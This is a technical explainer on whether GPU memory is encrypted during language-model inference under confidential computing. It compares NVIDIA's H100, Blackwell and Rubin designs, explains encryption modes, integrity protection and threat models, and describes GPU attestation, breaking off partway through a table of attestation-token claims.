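# Proving that GPU memory is encrypted during inference: verification methods and their limits

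## What it means for GPU memory to be encrypted while a model runs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and most large AI models run on GPUs in data centres. Very often, the people whose models or data are at risk do not own these machines. For example, a developer might copy a model that was expensive to train onto GPUs rented from a cloud provider, or a hospital might send patient notes to a model on a vendor's servers. On ordinary hardware, whoever runs the servers can read the model or the notes.

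Confidential computing refers to hardware features that block the operator's access to a customer's workload. Companies that offer it often summarize it by saying that the memory is encrypted, and customers would like to verify this during inference, when the model produces answers. But the claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

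### From the disk to the arithmetic units

Both a model's weights and its activations need protection. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. The activations are the intermediate values it computes from a user's prompt, and some of them are stored in the KV cache to reuse for later tokens (words or pieces of words). On an ordinary server, all of this data is plaintext in host memory and on the links between chips (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

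A confidential set-up encrypts the same data several times, under different keys, on the way to the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the route on a server with NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to offer confidential computing. The weights start on a disk encrypted with LUKS, the usual Linux disk encryption, and the prompt arrives under TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Software removes both layers inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's version works. An engine in the memory controller uses AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, to encrypt the virtual machine's private data as it leaves the processor chip for main memory (DRAM), and decrypts it on return. The chip's caches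 and registers hold plaintext, because encrypting them would slow down every cache hit and the design already treats the chip as trusted.

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so the GPU driver encrypts the data again with a session key that it shares with the GPU. The driver puts the result in a staging buffer, which is host memory outside the CVM's protection. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the link between the CPU and GPU, then decrypts it and writes it to its own memory. On the H100, that is 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked DRAM inside the same package as the GPU chip. Gu and colleagues examined the staging buffers and found that the payloads were encrypted but command metadata was in plaintext. They left open whether the same is true for the path that ordinary GPU programs use, which runs through closed-source NVIDIA software.

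| Place | Ordinary server | CVM with an H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and network | Up to the customer | Ciphertext (LUKS, TLS) |
| Host DRAM | Plaintext | Ciphertext |
| CPU caches and registers | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Plaintext | Ciphertext, apart from some metadata |
| GPU memory (HBM) | Plaintext | Plaintext, behind hardware firewalls |
| GPU caches and registers | Plaintext | Plaintext |

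Arithmetic units multiply and add ordinary numbers, so data has to be plaintext in the registers. (The exception is homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes for computing directly on ciphertext, which requires far more computation.) Memory outside the chip can still hold ciphertext. The CPU in an H100 server, for example, computes on plaintext but keeps ciphertext in its DRAM. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext within the GPU's device memory at runtime", which is a fair account of the H100 but too strong as a general rule. When someone says that memory is "encrypted during inference", they normally mean at most that data is ciphertext whenever it is outside the processor chip.

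### Encryption and access control

GPU memory is protected by access control, unlike the ciphertext above it in the table. In confidential mode, the H100 sets aside a compute protected region (CPR) of its memory, and hardware firewalls reject requests to that region from outside the GPU. The data stored there is not encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes protecting weights by obfuscating how they are laid out in GPU memory, describes the weights as plaintext in HBM, with an access-control layer governing who may read them.

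AMD's Secure Memory Encryption, the oldest of the four generations that Asad and colleagues describe, encrypts DRAM under one key for the whole system. A thief who removes a memory module gets ciphertext, but a program on the host with access to the memory gets plaintext, because the memory controller decrypts every read regardless of which program requested it. The machine's administrator can therefore read everything, even though the memory is fully encrypted. On the H100, the memory is unencrypted, but the administrator can't read anything sensitive in it if the firewalls hold.

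Real products combine encryption and access control. Under SEV-SNP, the hardware lets the hypervisor (the host software that manages virtual machines) read a confidential virtual machine's pages, but the hypervisor sees only ciphertext because each virtual machine has its own encryption key. The hardware blocks the hypervisor from writing to those pages by checking a table of page ownership. Newer AMD processors can also hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

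### What an observer can learn from ciphertext

Deterministic encryption, one of the two main styles of memory encryption, computes the ciphertext from only the key, the address and the value. The common form is AES-XTS, which Intel's TDX applies to each cache line, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). AES-XTS derives a number *T*, called the tweak, from the address and one key, and then stores *C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T*, where *P* is the plaintext, *E* is AES under a second key and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. Equal values produce ciphertexts that look unrelated at different addresses, but identical ciphertexts when a program writes them to the same address at different times.

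Counter-based encryption adds a number that increases with every write. The hardware encrypts the address and this counter together to produce a one-time pad, then stores *C = P ⊕ pad*. AES-GCM, which protects the PCIe transfers, works on this principle and adds an authentication tag.

Suppose a program writes three values in turn to one four-bit memory cell, and that the first and third are equal. (Real hardware works on 16-byte blocks.)

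| Write | Value | Deterministic ciphertext | Pad for this write | Counter-based ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0110 | 1011 | 1100 | 1010 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0100 | 1110 | 1101 |
| 3 | 0110 | 1011 | 1001 | 1111 |

Someone who sees only the deterministic column can tell that the value changed and then changed back. They would learn nothing from the counter-based column, provided that the hardware never reuses a pad. If the hardware had reused the first pad for the second write, the two ciphertexts would be 1010 and 1111, and their exclusive-or, 0101, would equal the exclusive-or of the two secret values.

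The leak in the deterministic column occurs in SEV-SNP. *Zebrafix* (2025), which proposes a software defence, states that the ciphertext at an address changes if and only if the plaintext does. An observer who can guess the likely values can also recover the plaintext. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, describes how researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue read encrypted memory off the wires and built a dictionary from ciphertext back to plaintext for data with few possible values. A language model's weights would leak little this way because they do not change after loading. The working buffers for activations are more exposed because the model overwrites them constantly.

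Memory encryption commonly uses a deterministic mode, XTS, because it needs no counters and no extra memory requests. On a link, messages pass in order, so each end can count them. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVIDIA's PCIe encryption this way. Memory has billions of blocks, which programs rewrite in any order, so each block would need its own counter. According to *MGX* (2020), Intel's older SGX design kept a 56-bit counter for every 64-byte block, with an overhead of 11% in storage and bandwidth. *SecDDR* (2022) calls XTS the industry standard for memory encryption, while noting the weakness in the toy example.

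### Integrity and freshness

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, which means that an outsider can't read the data. Integrity is a separate property, which means that the processor detects data that someone has altered. Freshness is narrower and means that a read returns the latest value rather than an old one that someone has put back.

Encryption alone does not protect memory against tampering or replay. An attacker who overwrites ciphertext with random bits cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but the processor will still decrypt it and use the corrupted data. An attacker can also save a block of ciphertext and restore it later. *SEVurity* (2020), which describes an attack on an earlier AMD design, lists both as still possible under address-dependent encryption with no integrity check.

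The standard defense against tampering is a message authentication code, a keyed checksum that the hardware stores beside each block and recomputes on reading. It does not stop replay, in which an attacker restores an old block along with its old checksum, because the two still match. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers prevent replay by building a tree of checksums over the whole memory and keeping its root on the chip, where an attacker cannot roll it back. Every check then requires additional memory accesses.

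Commercial products often do not fully protect memory against tampering and replay. SEV-SNP uses a table of page ownership to stop a hostile hypervisor from replaying old memory contents, but the table does not protect against a device attached to the memory bus. In a statement on one such attack, Intel conceded that its AES-XTS encryption provides only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not prevent tampering or replay. Confidentiality may be enough for a customer who fears theft of the weights, but one who relies on the model's answers also has reason to care about tampering and replay, because altering the weights changes the model.

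### Why decryption has to keep pace with memory

CPUs routinely encrypt their DRAM, but a GPU might not because of how much data a language model reads from memory.

The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU reads essentially all the weights from memory. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026), a proposal to stream weights over optical fibre, puts the weights at 90% to 99% of memory traffic in typical workloads. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, Patel and Singh (2026) conclude that tokens per second for a single request cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights.

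A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which just fits on one H100. The H100 reads its memory at 3.35 TB/s.

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 s

That is 21 milliseconds per token, or about 48 tokens per second at best. The KV cache adds little at moderate context lengths. Patel and Singh give 1.3 GB for a Llama model of this size with about 4,000 tokens of context, which takes less than half a millisecond to read. The GPU also can't keep the weights on the chip after the first pass, because NVIDIA lists the H100's second-level cache at 50 MB and the weights are 1,400 times larger.

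If the operator tried to keep plaintext weights out of GPU memory by sending them from the CVM over the encrypted PCIe link each time the model needed them, the transfers would be limited to the link's speed, which was about 4 GB/s on early H100 systems.

70 GB ÷ 4 GB/s = 17.5 s

A sentence of twenty tokens would take almost six minutes. Newer equipment helps only a little. At the roughly 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured on NVIDIA's B200, each token would still take 7 seconds. Serving many users together raises total output a good deal, because each pass over the weights produces a token for every user, but each user still waits 7 seconds for the next token. Practical systems therefore send the weights over the slow link once, at loading, and afterwards read them from GPU memory. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a confidential-computing design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, likewise decrypts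 the model before the first inference and leaves it decrypted in device memory for later ones.

The alternative is to encrypt data as it moves between the GPU chip and its memory, as CPUs do. All 70 GB of weights must then be decrypted for every token, so the time per token is at least 70 GB divided by the memory bandwidth or the decryption rate, whichever is lower. AES processes data in 16-byte blocks, so keeping up with an H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s requires about 209 billion blocks per second. Asad and Grunseid found that a single core of their server CPU reached about 13.9 GB/s on AES-GCM, so matching that bandwidth would take about 240 such cores.

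Dedicated circuits do much better than CPU cores but take up chip area. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (2020) modelled a GPU with one AES engine in each memory controller, totalling 48 GB/s, and found that the engines slowed the whole processor. At that rate, the 70 GB model would need about a second and a half per token. Xuan and colleagues likewise report that one engine is too slow and that running enough of them in parallel requires too much hardware. In their own simulated design, a single engine produces several pads at once with a few additional logic gates. Counters need not add the full 11%. Inference never changes the weights, and Xuan and colleagues cite several accelerator designs that generate the version numbers on the chip instead of fetching them from memory.

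Encrypting HBM at this speed has a high overhead, and a manufacturer has to design the encryption into the memory controllers from the start. An operator can't add it later in software and still serve the model at a useful speed. *CloakLM* calls the overhead "prohibitive", which is a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports.

### Whom the protection is supposed to stop

Whether any of this matters depends on whom the customer fears, and there are four usual candidates.

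The classic danger from another tenant, a customer who shares the GPU or uses it next, is that they find leftover data. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) notes that GPUs have historically lacked safeguards to stop one program from finding what another left in memory. Access control and reliable wiping between customers address this danger, and encryption adds little.

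The host's administrator, or an intruder with the same privileges, is harder to defend against. Gu and colleagues note that when confidential mode is off, an administrator can read the GPU's memory through the address windows that the GPU presents to the host. When it is on, the firewall blocks this. Access control can be enough here too, but the protection then depends entirely on the firewall and the firmware that sets it up.

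The two kinds of protection differ against someone with physical access, because a probe on a memory wire bypasses a firewall. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA's confidential mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as those using devices on the PCIe and DDR buses, but they put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues place the probing of HBM inside the GPU package in the second group because an attempt would very likely ruin the chip. This division of threats is somewhat awkward. Asad and colleagues observe that AMD's design distrusts the company that runs the hypervisor but trusts the company that houses the machine, even though they are typically the same company.

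Finally, neither kind of protection protects against the chip maker, which designs the circuits that generate the keys and signs the firmware that enforces the firewalls. Asad and colleagues write that a customer "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

### Five claims in one sentence

Even specialists use the word "encrypted" loosely. Wang and Oswald write that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, has "memory encryption", but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 protects PCIe transfers and leaves its HBM unprotected. Asad and Grunseid introduce their speed benchmarks by saying that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted "in GPU memory". They assume this rather than test it, and they state that they audit no security property, so their paper shouldn't be taken as evidence that the memory is encrypted.

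A customer is likely to hear several claims in "the memory is encrypted," and separating them clears up some of the confusion.

1. The chip can encrypt its memory. This is a fact about the design, the same for every unit of a model, and for the H100's HBM it is false.

2. Encryption is on. Many protections are optional. Gu and colleagues note that the H100 stores its confidential-mode setting in a small memory chip and applies a change only at the next reset, so the stored setting and the actual state of the GPU can differ. The same gap could open on a GPU with an encryption switch.

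3. This model's data is covered. Encryption may apply to some of the memory and not the rest. In an AMD CVM the guest software marks each page as private or shared, and shared pages stay outside the virtual machine's key. A GPU in confidential mode likewise has an unprotected region next to the protected one. A server that moves part of its KV cache out to host memory or disk has to protect it there as well.

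4. No readable copy exists elsewhere. An operator who once held the weights in plaintext may have kept them, on a backup disk or a second server. This is a negative claim about the whole world outside the chip, and nothing about the GPU itself can establish it.

5. The feared party lacks the key. More exactly, that party must have neither the key nor any way to make the chip use it on their behalf. AMD's original system-wide encryption fails here against the host's administrator, who never learns the key and has no need to. The claim can also fail with every piece of hardware working as designed. If the operator wrote the software that runs inside the CVM, the processor will decrypt each prompt and hand it to the operator's own code. An attestation, which is a signed report from the hardware on its identity, firmware and settings, can at best let the customer find out which code that is.

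## What manufacturers' documents say is encrypted

The first of the five claims, that a chip can encrypt its memory, depends on the chip's design, so the manufacturer's documents are a good place to start. Most of the documents covered here are from NVIDIA, which has about 92% of the accelerator market, according to a figure cited in *CloakLM*.

### How NVIDIA closes off the GPU

NVIDIA's design grew out of copy protection for films. Its GPUs already had a protected area of memory for decoded video frames. Any engine that read from this area would fault if it then tried to write elsewhere, except the display hardware, which sends frames to the screen. NVIDIA's engineers first adapted the idea to the Ampere generation of GPUs, where it could keep data secret but could not hide code or prevent tampering. They asked for the full set of features late in the development of the H100, part of the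 next generation, Hopper.

The H100 applies the same principle to its compute protected region (CPR). The firewall on the PCIe link stops the CPU from reaching the CPR or most of the GPU's control registers. Another firewall stops neighbouring GPUs from reaching them over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that confidential mode disables JTAG, a port for debugging chips, and limits the server's maintenance processor to basic information about the card's health.

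Firewalls block outside access to the CPR, but a program on the GPU could still copy secrets into unprotected GPU memory, which the host can read. The hardware therefore also prevents the GPU's own engines from writing outside the CPR unless it encrypts the data first. For ordinary programs, only the copy engines, which move data in bulk between the GPU and the host, can make these encrypted writes. They use AES-GCM with a 256-bit key.

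*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CVM because something trustworthy has to decrypt the data at the other end of the PCIe link. During start-up, the driver in the CVM and the GPU's firmware use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret key without sending it over the link. They then pass encrypted data through the staging buffers in host memory. NVIDIA says that commands and GPU programs also cross the link encrypted and signed, although Gu and colleagues found some command metadata in plaintext. If GPU memory runs short, the driver can move pages to the CVM by the same encrypted route.

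AES-GCM uses a number called the initialization vector, which changes with each message and is 96 bits long in NVIDIA's implementation. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a key is good for 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, after which NVIDIA's software replaces it automatically. Sending that many would take more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second. But NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes from the same month that running out of vectors will crash applications in one of its multi-GPU modes, so the part of the vector that counts messages must be much shorter than 96 bits. NVIDIA also says in the notes that the software cannot replace keys in that mode or on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. For the multi-GPU mode, it tells customers to restart the virtual machine instead.

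Newer hardware can avoid the staging buffers by combining TDISP, a protocol for admitting a device into a trusted execution environment (TEE), with IDE, which encrypts the PCIe link. The GPU can then read the CVM's memory directly if the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them all support the scheme. NVIDIA calls Blackwell the first "TEE-I/O capable" GPU because it supports this scheme. I/O means input and output, so the term does not cover encryption of the GPU's own memory.

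### What the H100 leaves in plaintext

Once data has passed the copy engines on an H100, nothing encrypts it again. The chip's designers state that its compute engines run unencrypted code on unencrypted data, and that the HBM "is not encrypted". Their reason is that they consider memory inside the package secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers, which sit between a processor and its memory and record the traffic. (How far HBM really resists probing is a question for physical inspection.)

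The designers mention this in a list of things that are as fast in confidential mode as outside it, including memory bandwidth. Speed may therefore have been a motive as well, but they do not say so. Either way, their statement is good evidence, because they know the design and a company has little reason to understate a security feature it sells.

Hopper also leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. The original confidential mode gave each CVM a single GPU, which is too little for the largest models. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one CVM, but dropped NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance. When a model is split across several GPUs, they exchange activations for every token, so on a Hopper server this part of the user's data crosses NVLink in plaintext.

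### Four product lines compared

NVIDIA's later products differ from the H100 in different ways.

| Product | Memory | Is the memory encrypted? | PCIe | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | HBM in the package; 3.35 TB/s on the H100 | No (stated for the H100) | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Plaintext in the eight-GPU mode |
| B200, B300 | HBM3E in the package; 8 TB/s | Not stated, and disputed | Encrypted, through staging buffers or on the link itself | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
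| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7 on the circuit board; 1.6 TB/s | Yes | Encrypted, through staging buffers | None: one GPU per CVM |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | HBM4 in the package; up to 22 TB/s | Not stated | Encrypted on the link itself | Encrypted across 72 GPUs |

The RTX PRO 6000 has the only clear "yes" in the memory column. NVIDIA states in its release notes that transactions between this GPU and its external DRAM are encrypted. The card is also a Blackwell product, but it uses GDDR, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board with exposed wiring. An interposer could be placed there, so the difference between this card and the H100 is consistent with the reason the H100's designers gave.

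The table shows what the hardware can do, which is sometimes more than a customer can use. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink. According to that month's release notes, however, each CVM could use only one B200, a limit described as temporary. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink did not show up in a CVM with eight GPUs, and learned that support would come in a later release. A later post confirms that it works with driver version 590. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

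### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

Published papers conflict on whether the B200 and closely related GPUs encrypt HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from September 2025, states that the B100 adds encryption for HBM and NVLink. *CloakLM*, from June 2026, states that HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell holds plaintext protected by access control.

NVIDIA's documents support the first paper's claim about NVLink. The paper cites no source for its claim about HBM, and it includes no test of a Blackwell GPU because no cloud provider then offered the B100 in confidential mode. Its prediction that memory encryption will make the B100 noticeably slower than the H100 in confidential mode depends on the same unsupported claim about HBM.

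*CloakLM* argues from the overhead of encryption, which is a reason to expect that NVIDIA would leave HBM unencrypted but isn't evidence that it did. The paper also describes Hopper and Blackwell together and says that NVLink traffic is encrypted on both, which is wrong for Hopper's eight-GPU mode. It may have made a similar mistake by assuming that a fact about Hopper's memory also applies to Blackwell.

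NVIDIA's release notes are more informative, even though they don't address the dispute. Their entries for confidential mode on the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 are nearly identical, and both mention one GPU per CVM, encrypted staging buffers and the lack of key replacement. The RTX PRO 6000 entry adds only the sentence about encrypted DRAM traffic. If the B200 had the same feature, leaving it out would be odd, especially since the B200 costs more and its buyers would want to know. The omission isn't conclusive, because the sentence refers to "external" memory, and someone writing about HBM, which is inside the package, might not have thought to include it.

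One line in the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions private keys for encrypting and decrypting the virtual machine and "GPU memories", which seems to suggest that HBM is encrypted. But the paper covers Hopper and Blackwell together, and Hopper's HBM isn't encrypted, so the line can't mean that for Hopper. It may refer to the keys for data entering and leaving the GPU. The rest of the paper lists encrypted NVLink and the new PCIe scheme as Blackwell's improvements, but not HBM encryption.

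Speed tests also reveal little about whether GPU memory is encrypted. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* attributes the small slowdown NVIDIA measured on a B300 system to work submission and transfers from the host, and does not mention memory encryption. But encryption hardware that kept up with the memory would cause negligible slowdown.

The B200 probably leaves its HBM unencrypted, but the best evidence for this is an omission, whereas for the H100 there is an explicit statement. Customers to whom this matters should ask NVIDIA for a written answer and assume the memory is plaintext until they receive one.

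### Vera Rubin and the word "protects"

Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's newest platform, and its NVL72 version combines 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in one rack. In a technical overview, NVIDIA describes the rack as a "fully encrypted, unified trusted execution environment". The overview lists TDISP, PCIe encryption, NVLink encryption between GPUs, and encryption on NVLink-C2C, the link that connects CPUs to GPUs and to other CPUs. All of these protect data as it moves between chips. NVIDIA introduces the list with "including", so it may be incomplete. But the overview doesn't say that Rubin's HBM4 or its new memory controllers encrypt data, even though it discusses both at some length.

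On its current product page, NVIDIA writes that the platform "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". This shouldn't be read as a claim that the memory is encrypted, because "protects" also applies to the registers, which hold plaintext. In an answer to a common question on the same page, NVIDIA writes that its technology "encrypts and protects data during execution", and lists Hopper as one of the supported platforms. Hopper's HBM is unencrypted, so that sentence can't be a promise of memory encryption either.

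The platform also makes it harder to support the third claim, that encryption covers all of this model's data. As conversations get longer, the KV cache outgrows the GPU's memory, so NVIDIA adds a shared store of flash drives that the GPUs reach over Ethernet. NVIDIA says the rack's network cards have engines for encrypting stored data, but it does not list the flash store among the encrypted paths or say who would hold the keys.

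### AMD, Google and other accelerators

SEV-SNP, the AMD memory encryption described earlier, is a CPU feature that encrypts the CPU's memory. A server can therefore have an AMD processor with encrypted memory and an H100 with unencrypted memory. If an operator's description of that server mentions "AMD memory encryption", the phrase applies only to the CPU's memory.

Wang and Oswald's table of popular GPUs from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Arm and Qualcomm lists confidential computing as a feature of the H100 alone. The AMD cards in the table are consumer models from 2017 and 2020, however, so it is little evidence about the accelerators that AMD sells to data centres. Those accelerators and Google's TPUs also use HBM inside the package, so their designers could give the same reason as NVIDIA for not encrypting it. A customer should not assume that the memory is encrypted unless the manufacturer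 states it.

### How a memory encryption engine works

In a GPU that encrypts its memory, an encryption engine sits on the chip between the last-level cache and the memory controllers. The simplest engine uses AES-XTS, which needs no counters and so adds no memory traffic. It still takes up chip area, uses power and adds a short delay to each read. GPUs tolerate this delay well because they keep thousands of threads in progress and can switch to another while one waits for data.

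A counter-based engine with integrity protection has more to do. To write a 64-byte block, it goes through four steps.

1. It adds one to the block's counter.
2. It makes a 64-byte pad, which takes four AES operations, and applies it to the data.
3. It computes an authentication tag from the ciphertext, the address and the counter.
4. It stores the ciphertext, the tag and the counter.

To read the block, the engine needs all three again. If the counter is already on the chip, the engine can prepare the pad while the ciphertext is still being fetched, and decryption then takes a single exclusive-or. The engine then checks the tag.

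There are too many counters to keep on the chip, so most are in the same exposed memory as the data, and an integrity tree has to protect them from replay. The engine packs eight counters and a tag into one 64-byte line and gives that line its own counter at the next level up. Eight of those counters share a line, and so on until the top level is small enough to keep on the chip.

For a GPU with 96 GB of memory, the counters would take up 12 GB. The levels above them would take up 1.5 GB, 188 MB, 23 MB and 3 MB, and the last of these could plausibly fit on the chip. The tags for the data, at 8 bytes per block, would take up another 12 GB. In the worst case, reading one block at a random address would require five extra fetches, one for the tag and one for each of the four off-chip levels, which would cut the useful bandwidth to a sixth.

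Language model inference avoids the worst case because it reads weights in long runs. Each line of counters or tags serves eight neighbouring blocks, so the counters and tags each add 12.5% to the traffic. The upper levels add just under 2%, for a total of about 27%. The table compares this with some designs that add less traffic.

| Design | Extra traffic when reading weights in order | Detects altered data | Detects old data put back |
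|---|---|---|---|
| AES-XTS alone | 0% | No | No |
| AES-XTS, 8-byte tag per 64 bytes | 12.5% | Yes | No |
| Counters, tags and a tree | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| Counters generated on the chip, 8-byte tag per 512 bytes | 1.6% | Yes | Yes |

The last design needs neither stored counters nor a tree because it uses the shortcut from the research accelerators that Xuan and colleagues cite. The shortcut is harder to use on a GPU than on a chip that runs only neural networks, because a GPU can run any program and the software would have to identify which memory holds weights for the hardware.

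### Whether encryption costs too much

The 27% increase in memory traffic shown in the table would matter commercially. On a card with a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, a model with 70 GB of weights takes at least 44 milliseconds per token. With 27% more traffic it would take about 56 milliseconds, so the maximum speed would fall from 23 tokens per second to 18. AES-XTS alone would not lower the maximum speed, as long as the encryption engines kept up with the memory.

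The best measurements of a language model running on encrypted memory come from tests on CPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* ran Llama 2 models on one Intel processor. Throughput was 3% to 7% lower under TDX than in an ordinary virtual machine, and 5% to 6% lower under SGX than on bare metal. The paper also timed each part of the model under TDX. The largest losses were in attention and one of the big matrix multiplications, both of which move a lot of data, and the paper concludes that memory encryption is a major contributor to the slowdown.

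That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment did not switch encryption off separately. TDX also forces the virtual machine to use smaller memory pages, which added 3% to 5% overhead in a test with two processors, so the overhead from encryption alone could be well below 7%. The total overhead shrank when the processor served more requests at once, because it then did more arithmetic per byte of weights. At a batch size of 64 with 16-bit numbers, the total was 2%.

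These percentages could carry over to a GPU, even though its memory is much faster, because each memory controller would have its own encryption engine, which would only need to keep up with that controller's share of the traffic. A design with too few engines can't keep up, like the GPU simulated in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, whose engines handled 48 GB/s in total.

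The RTX PRO 6000 is a direct test of whether a manufacturer can provide enough AES engines. NVIDIA's datasheet (2025) lists 96 GB of GDDR7 and a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s. Encrypting traffic at that rate takes 100 billion AES operations per second, about 33 times the capacity of the simulated engines. NVIDIA sells the card, so it evidently found the overhead of encrypting a large GPU's memory acceptable in this case.

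HBM is faster, but not so much faster that the comparison is invalid. The H100 would need 2.1 times the encryption capacity of the RTX PRO 6000, and the B200 would need 5 times. The B200 consists of two very large chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, so each chip would need 2.5 times. For Rubin, at 22 TB/s, the factor is nearly 14. The encryption engines would take chip area and power away from computation, and NVIDIA might reasonably decide against that for memory it already considers hard to tap. *CloakLM*'s word "prohibitive" is too strong for the H100 and the B200, but it is harder to say whether it is too strong for Rubin.

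NVIDIA leaves out details that would make the test more decisive. The release notes do not name the cipher or say whether the card detects tampering and replay, so its encryption engines could be of the simplest kind. The datasheet does not say whether the card still reaches 1,597 GB/s with encryption on. Benchmarking the same card with confidential mode on and off, using a model limited by memory bandwidth, would provide much of the answer.

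### What a specification is worth

For the RTX PRO 6000, the release notes support the first of the five claims, that the chip can encrypt its memory, but only on NVIDIA's word. The notice at the end states that the document "shall not be regarded as a warranty of a certain functionality". In it, NVIDIA also accepts no responsibility for errors, reserves the right to change the document without notice and says that it does not necessarily test every parameter of each product. Such notices are routine in the industry and do not suggest that the claim is false, but a customer who needs a guarantee has to get it in a contract.

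Outsiders would have trouble checking the statement by reading further, because the design of the memory controllers is secret. The release notes would read the same even if the engines had a flaw, such as a key shared by every card.

Documents are more useful for ruling encryption out than for proving it. The H100's designers write that its HBM is unencrypted, a limit they could have left out and that no software update can remove. An operator who says that an H100's memory is encrypted during inference is therefore wrong about the HBM, whatever other evidence they offer. The same claim about an RTX PRO 6000 may be true, but the customer still has to find out whether the rented machine contains that card and whether confidential mode is on.

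## Signed reports from the GPU

Attestation is a GPU's signed report on itself. Manufacturers' documents describe a whole product line, whereas attestation is meant to describe the particular GPU running a customer's model, so that the customer can check the machine before trusting it with anything secret. Of the five claims about memory encryption, attestation bears most directly on the second, that encryption is on.

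### From a fused key to a signed report

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the message hasn't changed since. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on every GPU chip. According to NVIDIA, software, firmware and the host never have access to this key.

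The GPU signs its reports with a key other than its identity key. Before signing, it goes through secure boot, where each piece of firmware must pass a signature check before it runs. Gu and colleagues pieced together the order of these checks for the H100, partly from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. On some boards, a separate security chip checks the firmware of the GPU's first processor, and that processor's read-only boot code checks it again. The first processor then checks the initial firmware of a second processor, which manages the GPU, and that firmware checks the remaining firmware before running it. Some of these firmware images come from the NVIDIA driver rather than from the card, but the GPU won't run any image without NVIDIA's signature.

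The GPU also hashes certain firmware as it loads. It combines the hashes with its fused secret to derive a second key pair, called the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key. It uses the identity key to sign a certificate, which is a statement that the attestation key belongs to this GPU.

The verifier, which is the software that checks the report, then works through six steps.

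1. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number of 32 bytes that it uses only once. The GPU has to include the nonce in its report, so an operator can't hand over an old report.
2. It collects a chain of five certificates, in which each vouches for the next. The attestation and device identity certificates come from the GPU. The other three, for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority, come from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
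3. It asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It checks the report's signature and nonce.
5. It downloads two files of reference values from NVIDIA and checks their signatures. One file covers the firmware that the driver loads, and the other covers the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
6. It compares the measurements in the report, which are hashes of firmware and settings, with the values that the two files allow. A single mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

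In confidential mode, the GPU won't run ordinary programs until someone switches it to a "ready" state. According to NVIDIA, the GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. The user or the control software has to give a separate command, and could presumably give it without having checked anything, so a GPU in the ready state may not have passed attestation.

The verifier can run inside the CVM or as a remote service, such as the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. NVIDIA's local verifier is open source and simple to set up, but a remote customer can rely on its result only if they already trust the CVM it runs in. Both kinds of verifier get reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

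### One token, claim by claim

The remote service returns its result as a token, a signed piece of text that other software can read. NVIDIA follows RFC 9711, an internet standard for such tokens, and issues one overall result with a separate set of claims for each device. Intel (2026) published a sample token for a machine with B200 GPUs. These are its most important claims about the first GPU.

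| Claim | Value | Meaning | Bearing on memory encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware model | GB100 | The design of the chip | Shows which of the manufacturer's documents apply |
| Nonce match | True | The GPU signed this report on request | None |
| Certificate status | Valid | The chain leads to NVIDIA, with nothing expired or revoked | None |
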